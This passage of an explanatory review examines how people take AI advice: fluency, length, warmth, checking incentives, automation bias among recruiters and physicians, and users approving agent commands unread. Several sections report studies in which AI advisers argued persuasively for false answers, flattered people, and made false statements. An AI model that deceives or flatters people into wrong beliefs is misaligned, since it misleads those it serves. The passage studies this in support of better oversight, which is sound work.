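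The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. Efendić's participants thought the slow algorithm had tried harder, but did not think its prediction was more accurate. Rating a machine as "thoughtful" is close to saying it tried hard, and trusting its information is close to believing the information is accurate. If these measures are comparable, both experiments suggest that a delay makes a machine seem to have put in more effort, but that people see this as little reason to believe it.

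People's experience of AI has also changed since 2020. Tan and colleagues note that users can now often choose between a quick reply and a slower mode that reasons longer to be more accurate. Someone who has used both is right to expect more accurate answers from the slower one. A long wait within the same mode is harder to interpret, because the question may be difficult or the server may just be busy.

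Other evidence contradicts Efendić and colleagues more directly. *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment on advice-taking with 116 students and money at stake. The students showed less algorithm aversion when the AI took longer to respond, both on tasks that people do by intuition and on tasks that need slow thought. Efendić and colleagues also mention a supplementary study in which participants rated slow predictions as more accurate, whether they came from colleagues or algorithms, as long as the adviser had average expertise.

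It isn't clear whether a faster AI is generally more persuasive or less. None of these experiments shows whether speed makes people accept more wrong advice, and Tan's tasks had no wrong answers. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people believed the AI more than they believed human advisers, but speed was probably not the reason. The researchers slowed GPT-5 by a tenth of a second per character, so the typical gap between its messages was 30 seconds, against 32 for human advisers. The AI still delivered about four times as much text in that time.

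### A bare answer compared with a conversation

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how much the AI's text can affect whether people accept its advice. About half of the 420 students discussed each question with the AI. The others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct without giving reasons. On the last question, the AI always contradicted a student's confident, correct answer. Students accepted the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after the one-line hint.

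| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Accepted the wrong answer after a conversation | Accepted the wrong answer after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Random switching would produce only about 3%, so even a bare hint from an adviser with no known errors had some influence. Conversation increased acceptance in every row. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of acceptance by about eight in conversation and five for hints, a difference that could easily be chance. Talking to the AI therefore seems to have made it more persuasive without making students much more sensitive to its record.

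The experiment cannot show that fluent wording caused the difference. The conversational advisor also gave reasons and answered objections, and the conversation took up to five minutes. The instructions also described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the conversation partner an advisor. Students later rated the conversational advisor as more persuasive and likeable than the hint, but also as more likely to be mistaken.

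Conversation did some good too. On the first four questions, students without feedback who disagreed with the AI responded as follows:

| | Accepted true advice | Accepted false advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | +0.57 |

Students accepted false advice 16 percentage points more often after a conversation than after a hint, and true advice 56 points more often. If half of the advice in such disagreements is true, students would reach the right answer about 67% of the time after a conversation and 47% after a hint. A student who refused to talk to the AI would avoid some errors but miss many more corrections. This benefit is less certain than it appears in the table, because students accepted true advice only slightly more often than false advice in the first conversation.

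### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of length. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's PaLM2, all now old, answered multiple-choice and trivia questions, and people judged from the text alone how likely each answer was to be right. In the main comparison, 179 people saw answers in three lengths. The shortest was a single statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The middle version added a brief reason and typically totalled 24 to 34 words, and the longest had between 64 and 115.

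People were more confident in an answer when it came with a reason, and more confident still when the reason was long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. This probability was 0.57 for the nine-word statements and 0.54 for the long explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

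Each model assigns a probability to the answer it gives, but readers don't see it. By the same measure, these probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Most of the information about the models' reliability therefore did not reach the reader. Wording can convey doubt, though, and people's confidence in an answer fell clearly when the researchers had a model begin with "I am not sure".

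Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the hidden probability. In these cases, people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them knew too little to tell which other option was better when the model's answer was doubtful. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

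Deferring to the model was therefore sensible for these readers, even though it was right only about half the time. The extra confidence they got from longer explanations is harder to defend, and it could do harm when a reader has to choose between acting on an answer and looking for a better source.

### Why good writing tells people less when it comes from a machine

People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. With human advisers this is often a reasonable shortcut, because someone who understands a subject can usually explain it, while someone who is guessing is more likely to ramble or contradict themselves. How much weight clear writing deserves depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

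odds that advice is right after reading it = odds before reading × (share of right answers that read well / share of wrong answers that read well)

Suppose a colleague's advice is right half the time, and she explains it clearly in 80% of cases when she is right and 40% when she is wrong. A clear explanation is twice as likely when she is right, so it raises the chance that her advice is right to 67%. A muddled explanation is three times as likely when she is wrong, so it lowers the chance to 25%. Now suppose a chatbot is also right half the time but writes clearly in 98% of cases whether it is right or wrong. A clear explanation then leaves the chance at 50%, but a reader who treats the chatbot's prose like the colleague's will put it at 67%. The reader also loses the warning that a muddled explanation from the colleague would give.

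There is some evidence that people judge chatbots by how plausible their answers sound. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

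In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers' explanations gave listeners some clue to whether an answer was true. When advisers had to argue against their own first answer in the final conversation, their success rate was 48 points higher if the assigned answer was true than if it was false. When they defended their own first answer, the difference was only 13 points. People seem to argue badly for a claim they know to be wrong, but a sincere mistake is harder to spot because the adviser believes it. People still accepted most of GPT-5's false answers, even though it could have given the right ones if the researchers had allowed it to.

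AI writing does give some clues about whether the advice is true. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers used mathematics and general principles less often when they argued for a false answer, and they were more likely to begin by acknowledging the other person's view. They also made at least one false statement in 94% of these conversations, compared with 7% when they argued for the truth. Readers who knew enough to check the statements would therefore have had much more evidence than readers who judged by the quality of the prose.

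Conversation may make false information more believable. Yazan and colleagues report that Anderl and colleagues found in 2024 that people considered information more credible in a conversation than in static text, and were worse at detecting its inaccuracies. Jones's students, however, told true advice from false better in conversation than from hints. Being able to question an adviser may help people in a way that reading a friendly question-and-answer format does not, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

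### Warmth and flattery

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's friendliness affects how readily people agree with it and whether they check its answers. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4.1 to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half the participants saw a neutral version. The others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis throughout and an offer to explore the topic further at the end. Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

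People were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm, but warmth had no detectable effect on whether they checked an answer. The estimated effect on agreement was 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.030), which roughly doubles the odds. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with a warm one's.

The estimated effect of warmth was almost the same for right answers (0.66, p = 0.057) as for wrong ones, although the researchers emphasise that it was statistically significant only for wrong answers. The results therefore give no reason to think that warmth works better for falsehoods. It more likely made people slightly more willing to agree with anything. For all answers together, the estimate was 0.47 and could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The evidence that warmth matters at all is therefore modest,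 but the two versions of the chatbot also differed only mildly in warmth. People rated the neutral one's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.66.

When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone. Three counted the tone in the chatbot's favour and four against it. One of the four complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

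Whether people checked answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, though they rated their trust after the task, which may have affected their ratings. People were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, which suggests they didn't notice anything suspicious in the wrong ones.

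Visiting more websites didn't detectably improve accuracy either. The questions were hard partly because online sources conflicted, and Yazan and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one page that agreed with the chatbot. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, but they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Flattery may have a stronger effect than general friendliness. Jones and colleagues used an AI to label the tactics in all 3,563 of their conversations. Flattery in the adviser's first message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of changing the other person's answer, even after adjusting for whether that person had opened with a question or an objection. Appeals to authority were associated with failure to change the answer when the researchers analyzed each tactic separately. The study didn't assign tactics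 at random, so advisers may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. An AI can be very persuasive with little flattery. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, yet people accepted GPT-5's answer in 83% of first disagreements.

### Do people accept AI advice faster?

Acceptance rates don't establish that people accept advice from an AI more quickly than advice from a person, though this is plausible. People who accept 83% of an AI's answers may think longer about each one than people who accept 65% of a human adviser's. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations with AI and human advisers were about equally long, at 5.8 and 5.6 messages, and longer conversations were neither more nor less likely to end in acceptance.

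A few studies have timed people's decisions after AI advice, but they had no human adviser for comparison. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who saw an AI's recommendation took 41 seconds on average to make an estimate, about as long as people with no help. Those who also saw supporting evidence took 57 seconds, presumably because they had more to read. This is one reason to doubt that an AI's long messages would lead to quick decisions, even if they make people more likely to accept the advice.

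*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) timed how long people took to decide whether to revise a belief after an AI's recommendation. Those who took longer were more likely to change their belief, and changed it further. This is the opposite of what one might expect if people mostly accepted AI advice without thinking. However, participants answered by moving a slider, so changing an answer took extra time in itself, and the paper warns against treating the link as causal. People typically took only two seconds when the AI confirmed a strong belief and they left it unchanged, but these quick decisions didn't require them to accept anything new.

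Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims faster with a chatbot than by reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall. They were less accurate when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. The study compared the chatbot with an encyclopedia, so it doesn't show whether people would have decided more slowly if a person had given them the same explanation. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human, make it wrong half the time, and record people's first answers and how long they took to give their final ones.

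## How a more accurate and efficient adviser can let more errors through

People can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, for instance by looking for a second source. When the chatbot becomes more accurate, checks turn up fewer mistakes, so people have less reason to check. They then let through a larger share of the remaining mistakes, and sometimes more mistakes in total than before.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

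Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches half of all errors, and each error that gets through wastes 60 minutes of the user's time. On average, a check saves 30 minutes multiplied by the chatbot's error rate, so it saves more time than it takes only if the error rate is above 2/30, or about 6.7%.

If the chatbot is wrong 8% of the time, the user should check, and 4% of decisions end up wrong. If its error rate falls to 6%, the user should stop checking, and 6% of decisions end up wrong.

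| Chatbot's error rate | Is checking worthwhile? | Wrong decisions | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 10% | 8.0 minutes |
| 10% | Yes | 5% | 5.0 minutes |
| 8% | Yes | 4% | 4.4 minutes |
| 6% | No | 6% | 3.6 minutes |
| 4% | No | 4% | 2.4 minutes |
| 2% | No | 2% | 1.2 minutes |

(The cost is the time spent checking plus the average time lost to errors.)

The improvement from 8% to 6% makes wrong decisions 50% more common, but it reduces the average time lost to checking and errors from 4.4 to 3.6 minutes. The user saves 2 minutes of checking and loses only 1.2 more minutes to errors, so stopping is the right choice. A more accurate chatbot can't, on average, harm someone who knows the error rate and bears the consequences of the errors, because they could keep checking as before and would stop only if that left them better off. This is the best reply to the worry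 about better advisers, and it holds even where errors become more common.

The sudden rise in errors also depends on the check being all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend looking for a mistake in an AI's draft. The worker should stop when another minute of looking would save less than a minute of later trouble, and this point comes at the same remaining risk of a missed mistake however good the AI is.

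In Lijo's example, a mistake takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, and a missed one loses 600 minutes. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, less than a minute is enough. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a mistake. A more accurate AI therefore makes the work "faster, not cleaner" until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

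Some real checks can be shortened like this, but others, such as a phone call to a pharmacist, can't. Users could also save effort by checking only the doubtful answers, if they could pick them out. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty did not check its wrong answers significantly more than its right ones.

There is some evidence that better AI can speed up people's work without improving its quality. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes experiments in which professionals worked with models of different quality. Each year of AI progress cut the time they took by about 8%. The models' own output got better, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. This could be because people checked the output less, or because they edited good output until it was no better than their usual work.

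### When the user overestimates the adviser

A user who doesn't know the AI's error rate can lose time by trusting it too much. Suppose 10% of drafts in Lijo's example contain a mistake, but the worker believes only 1% do. They check each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 and let mistakes through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. They save about 12 minutes per draft but lose about 46 minutes later to the extra mistakes. Trusting the AI too little wastes much less time, about 7 minutes per draft for a worker who believes the rate is 10% when it is really 1%.

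It takes many checks to be confident that an adviser is good enough to leave unchecked. In the first example, where a check catches half of all errors, a user would need 89 checks in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 6.7%. Few people are likely to check a chatbot that many times. Once people stop checking, they may not notice if the chatbot gets worse or their questions get harder.

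In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos in three rounds, some with an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers silently replaced the assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy dropped to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video. Among those who had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 points lower than in the group without AI. People had good reason to trust an assistant that had been right for two rounds, but those who skipped the video had no way to notice the change.

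### When someone else pays for the error

A better adviser can also make things worse overall when the user bears only part of the damage. Suppose an error still wastes 60 minutes, 20 of the user's and 40 of a customer's. Checking is then worthwhile for the user only if the error rate is above 2 / (0.5 × 20), or 20%.

| | AI wrong 22% of the time | AI wrong 18% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user check? | Yes | No |
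| Wrong decisions | 11% | 18% |
| Average cost to the user | 4.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Average cost to the customer | 4.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Total cost | 8.6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

The AI has improved and the user is better off, but the customer loses more than the user gains. A lawyer who pastes an AI's summary into a client's letter is in a similar position to the user if the client suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

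An employer could try to solve this by paying for accuracy, but the bonus needed rises as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for each correct decision, and a 2-minute check catches half of all errors. Checking then raises the chance of a correct decision by half the error rate, so the bonus must be worth at least 2 / (0.5 × error rate) minutes of pay to make the check worthwhile. That is 50 minutes of pay at an error rate of 8%, and 400 minutes at 1%.

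In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the problem is general. If pay is proportional to accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy may be cheaper, but their cost also grows without limit as the AI's errors become rare. The proofs assume that workers care only about money and effort, which is too pessimistic an assumption for many nurses and accountants.

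Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had already found the same problem with simpler payments. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, their work implies that a company might sensibly choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or use the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

### When rare errors become harder to spot

The examples so far assume that a check always catches half of the errors, but people miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If the error rate fell from 8% to 6% and the share people caught fell from a half to a fifth, wrong decisions would rise from 4% to 4.8%, even if people still checked every answer.

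People may also lose the skill to check. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening to people who supervise AI. In the first example, if lack of practice cut the share of errors caught to a quarter, checking would be worthwhile only above an error rate of 13.3%. At an error rate of 10%, a user would stop checking, and wrong decisions would double from 5% to 10%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which more capable AI can lead workers who are bad at spotting errors to hand over too much and produce worse work.

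### Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of whether better AI makes people careless. It starts from a model in which a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and can then make an effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. If the effort takes away a tenth of the value of a correct decision, the recruiter makes that effort only when the chance that the candidate is good is between 10% and 90%.

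The recruiter is always right if the AI is useless, because they always make the effort, or if it is perfect, because they can simply follow it. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes follows the AI without making the effort and is sometimes wrong, so a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. The recruiter still isn't worse off, because the saved effort outweighs the errors. In the model, effort makes people infallible, but Dell'Acqua expects the same tension if it only makes them more accurate.

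Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each and decide whom to interview for a job that needed mathematics. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skill, so each decision had a correct answer. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with an AI knew its accuracy from the instructions. The recruiters judged the first four résumés alone and the next eight with their AI, if they had one, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results cover only the last 32 résumés, which the recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, depending on their accuracy.

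| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, weighted by confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

(The figures for the AI groups add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average without AI.)

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, a clear difference, but the two groups did not differ detectably in how often they clicked to see more information. The 75% group made slightly more correct decisions, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group came close to a clear lead only on the score that gave extra credit for confident correct decisions (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

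Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters without any AI, so the image of falling asleep doesn't quite fit. Recruiters with the 75% AI took about 50% longer than either group, perhaps because they were weighing a doubtful recommendation against their own view.

Collins (2024) points out a larger problem in *Human-AI collaboration*, which is that recruiters with either AI would have done better by following it blindly. Those who used the 85% accurate AI were right only about 74% of the time, and those who used the nearly perfect AI lost about 14 percentage points by overruling it. A firm that wanted the most correct decisions should have used the better AI without recruiters, rather than giving recruiters a worse one.

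Collins also notes that the instructions differed in their wording as well as their accuracy figures. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording could have caused the difference in time. Collins expects the result for time to replicate, but not the one for accuracy.

There seems to be no direct replication. The closest test is in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Paid online participants judged whether statements were true, and could see an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was. They made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, but the loss from reduced effort was too small to cancel the benefit of better information.

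Suppose one AI rates every statement 70% likely to be true, and a better one sorts the same statements into 90% likely and 50% likely. If people put much less effort into checking the 90% statements, the better AI could lower their overall accuracy. But Agarwal and colleagues found that, on average, people did better when the estimates were more spread out. People still relied too little on confident estimates, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people.

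In both experiments, people put in less effort with a more accurate or more confident AI. Neither experiment gives good evidence that this makes their decisions worse, and in both, people would often have gained by deferring more to the AI.

### Approving an agent's actions unread

Errors in both experiments were more common than those of a good AI in daily use. Better evidence on rare errors comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many ask the user for permission before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they look harder at some requests than at others.

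Anthropic tested how well people review commands by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The company was arguing for the automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, 13.6% is very low. The AI stayed the same during a session, so the fall can't be a response to a better AI. Users may have seen dozens of harmless requests and expect another, or they may be tired. Either way, a person who answers requests all day may barely be checking them.

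Many users never see an agent's requests for approval, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That would explain why people reject so many plans and so few commands. Reading one plan is much faster than reading a hundred commands, and it is a good check as long as the agent follows the plan.

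### Errors per decision and total errors

A faster adviser also lets people make more decisions. Suppose someone makes ten decisions an hour with advice that is wrong 20% of the time, and accepts 40% of the wrong advice. They make 0.8 errors an hour (10 × 0.2 × 0.4). With a faster and more accurate adviser, they make sixty decisions an hour. Only 5% of the advice is wrong, but they accept 80% of the wrong advice, so they make 2.4 errors an hour (60 × 0.05 × 0.8).

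Errors per decision have halved, from 8% to 4%, while errors per hour have tripled. People who warn that AI will amplify errors can mean either measure, and in this example they would be right only about errors per hour. Total errors rise whenever the number of decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

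Speed can itself lead users to accept more advice. At ten decisions an hour, a user has six minutes for each, enough for a 2-minute check. At sixty an hour, the user has one minute for each and can't check them all, even if they want to.

Whether the extra errors do harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the person would have made the other fifty decisions without advice and got 10% of them wrong, they would have made 5 errors on top of the 0.8, so the faster adviser prevents more than half of the total. If nobody would have made those decisions, the extra errors are new, and one has to weigh them against the benefits of the extra correct decisions. For example, a bank that approves six times as many loans may do more good but also ruin more borrowers.

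### When many people get the same wrong answer

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether reheated rice is safe, and each asks a different friend. If the friends are wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, about 50 people get wrong advice. If everyone instead asks the same chatbot, which is also wrong on about 5% of such questions and gives everyone the same answer, nobody gets wrong advice on 95% of questions, and all 1,000 people do on the other 5%. The average is 50 people per question in both cases, but a hospital that can treat 50 people with food poisoning may not be able to treat 1,000. Real chatbots fall between these two cases because their answers vary with the wording of the question.

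Shared errors also make it harder to learn from other people. If the man with the rice asks a neighbour who got her answer from the same chatbot, he learns very little from her agreement.

Advice can even make people's individual guesses more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 150. Their guesses are typically off by 40, but the high and low ones cancel out, so the average is only about one sweet off. A chatbot then tells them all that the answer is 110, and each person moves halfway towards it. The typical error falls from 40 to 28, but the group's average is now 130, which is 20 too low. Adding more people would not help, because they would also move towards the same wrong number.

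Extra reviewers may not help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people looking for a rare type of white blood cell in images. It explains that reviewers who see similar proportions of rare cases can develop the same bias, so combining their judgements does not reliably remove the errors. A second reviewer who has also seen hundreds of correct answers from an AI may therefore miss the same mistake as the first.

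One advantage of a shared error is that the chatbot's maker can correct it for everyone at once if someone reports it. If each check has an independent 50% chance of finding the error, at least one of ten users who check will find it 99.9% of the time. But when a user spends 2 minutes on a check, most of the benefit goes to other users. As in the example with the customer, each user may sensibly decide not to check, even when a few checks would be worthwhile for the group.

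## Do expertise and high stakes protect people?

People have more reason to check advice when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they catch more mistakes when they know the subject. High stakes and expertise should therefore both make people less likely to accept wrong advice. But they could do this by making people reject more advice of every kind, so it also matters how often people accept correct advice.

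### Paying people to be right

Most experiments require an answer, although in everyday life people can often say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer any question. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film or the vehicle a character drives. Some participants had access to an AI, which tended to invent answers and was nearly always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that online text rarely describes.

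In Study 1a, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. The AI failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with recordings of its wrong answers. People declined to answer 44% of the questions without these recorded answers and 3% with them.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence. Study 3 dropped the ratings and added a reminder of the payment to every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

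| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(All figures are shares of the six questions. The remaining answers were wrong.)

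In Study 3, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 87% among people who were not paid for accuracy. Of that increase, 30 points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 from questions they would have got right. Some of those right answers would have been lucky guesses, since green, brown and blue all counted as correct for the turtle. Among people without this payment in Study 2, average confidence was also far higher for those with the AI (75.9 out of 100) than for those without it (29.6).

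Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, it reduced requests for the AI's advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. In Studies 3 and 4, people with the AI also declined to answer about 6 percentage points more often when they were paid. But they still declined far less often than people without the AI, and this cost them money. At the rates in Study 3, the average person lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

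The extra correct answers probably came from people rejecting the AI's advice rather than looking things up. If payment had made people search for answers elsewhere, those without the AI should have improved as well, and they did only in Study 2. The experiments can't show whether payment made people better at judging advice, because almost all of the advice was wrong, so anyone who became more reluctant to accept it would have scored higher. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, where the chatbot was right about half the time, a bonus combined with feedback improved people's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

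Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions on which it failed. Under the payment scheme, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 2, paid participants who had the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they had a 73.5% chance of being right, they would have gained almost 5 cents per question by answering. Their mistake was therefore being too confident, since answering was reasonable at that level of confidence.

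How serious that mistake is depends on the AI. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, because it was easy to build into their survey. In July 2026 they put the same questions to three leading models. Under their marking scheme, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly did so on three. Someone who copied GPT-5.5's answers would have got 83% right, about three times what people managed alone. Declining fewer questions would mostly have helped that person, except on the question about the vehicle, where GPT-5.5 confidently named a scooter instead of a car.

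Ten cents is also a very small stake. The most anyone could win, or lose through errors, was 60 cents, and anyone who wanted to finish quickly might have happily given that up. Professionals who make high-stakes decisions every day are a better test of whether people take more care when it matters.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers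 Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap in correct diagnoses was about 29 points on the other three. It was probably larger among the physicians who looked at ChatGPT's answer.

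This gap combines two effects. Physicians with flawed advice may have abandoned diagnoses they would have got right alone, and they also missed the help that correct advice gave the other group. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no group that worked without AI. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. It tested a remedy for automation bias rather than the harm from flawed advice, so both groups received the errors.

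Some evidence suggests that wrong AI advice leaves health professionals worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 professionals. Correct AI recommendations greatly improved their accuracy, but incorrect ones made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering a question, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer. Collecting a first answer let the researchers see who changed their mind.

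The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. If we treat these as acceptance rates, d′ (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) is about 0.74 and c (reluctance to accept advice) is zero. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, d′ was 0.43 and c was 0.63. The dermatologists were therefore better at judging advice than the average participant in those experiments, and more willing to accept it.

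The physicians would still have done better by accepting all of CORA's advice. The study's figures imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians achieved with its help. They rejected correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and gave up a correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. They therefore lost more correct answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much, although in a clinic one wrong treatment could outweigh several missed improvements.

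Whether physicians switched depended heavily on the citations:

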